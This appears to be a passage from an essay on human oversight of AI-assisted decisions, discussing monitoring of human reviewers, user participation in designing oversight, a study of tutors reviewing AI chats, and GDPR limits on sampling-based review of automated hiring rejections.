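Their most awkward proposal is to monitor the reviewers. Software could track whether people spend less time on each review, disagree less often or stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. It could also plant known errors and record who misses them. The authors acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. People also learn to satisfy a measure. If the shop required 60 seconds per refund, Ben could leave the window open that long without checking the refund.

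Checks that use planted errors are harder to pass without looking at the work, and the paper suggests responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. A company could make staff more likely to trust that it will respond this way by giving managers only the team's results. It would then be unable to identify a single reviewer who misses everything, but staff would have less reason to hide how they work.

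### Letting users shape the rules

Users can help design these arrangements. In a 2023 study, Wesley Deng and colleagues interviewed practitioners at companies that already involve users in finding harmful AI behaviour. The practitioners struggled to recruit and reward suitable users, to guide them without steering them, and to turn their reports into changes. A company that invites employees to report faults doesn't have to recruit them, but it will also face the problem of turning their reports into changes.

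By taking part in the workshops, the tutors helped turn their private sharing of conversations into an official feature, and several said they valued the contact with colleagues. In the questionnaires, however, seven of the eight rated the oversight task as equally sociable or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature may have made the tutors more aware of what was missing.

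The tutors also used the new features in ways the researchers hadn't intended. One saved conversations to discuss with colleagues. Another used the messages to students to comment on specific AI mistakes, because the feedback form covered only the whole chat. A strict interface would have prevented these uses and hidden the need for more precise feedback.

Formal rules can remove useful flexibility in the same way. If the shop required Amina's call to the warehouse for every refund, staff would waste time calling about inexpensive items such as lamps and might start recording calls they hadn't made. A better rule would require evidence of the return for expensive items and let employees choose how to get it. The shop could then revise the rule when employees find a better source of evidence.

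### When the law requires more than a good-enough check

Dhanorkar and colleagues expect legal duties of oversight to conflict with the efficient shortcuts they observed. Sampling could create such a conflict if, for example, a hiring tool rejects 200 applicants and a recruiter reads 20 of the applications at random. The recruiter may discover that the tool misreads foreign qualifications, which would help the company correct it. But no one has reviewed the other 180 applications. If the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions apply to those applicants, even a well-designed sample doesn't provide the meaningful human involvement that would take their cases outside the rule.

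Requiring the recruiter to approve all 200 rejections might not solve the problem. Faas and colleagues cite Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, who argue that a person who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it, and that routine approval provides no oversight. Assessing 200 applications properly, at ten minutes each, would take more than 33 hours. An employer who can't spare that time would have to let the tool reject fewer people or none.
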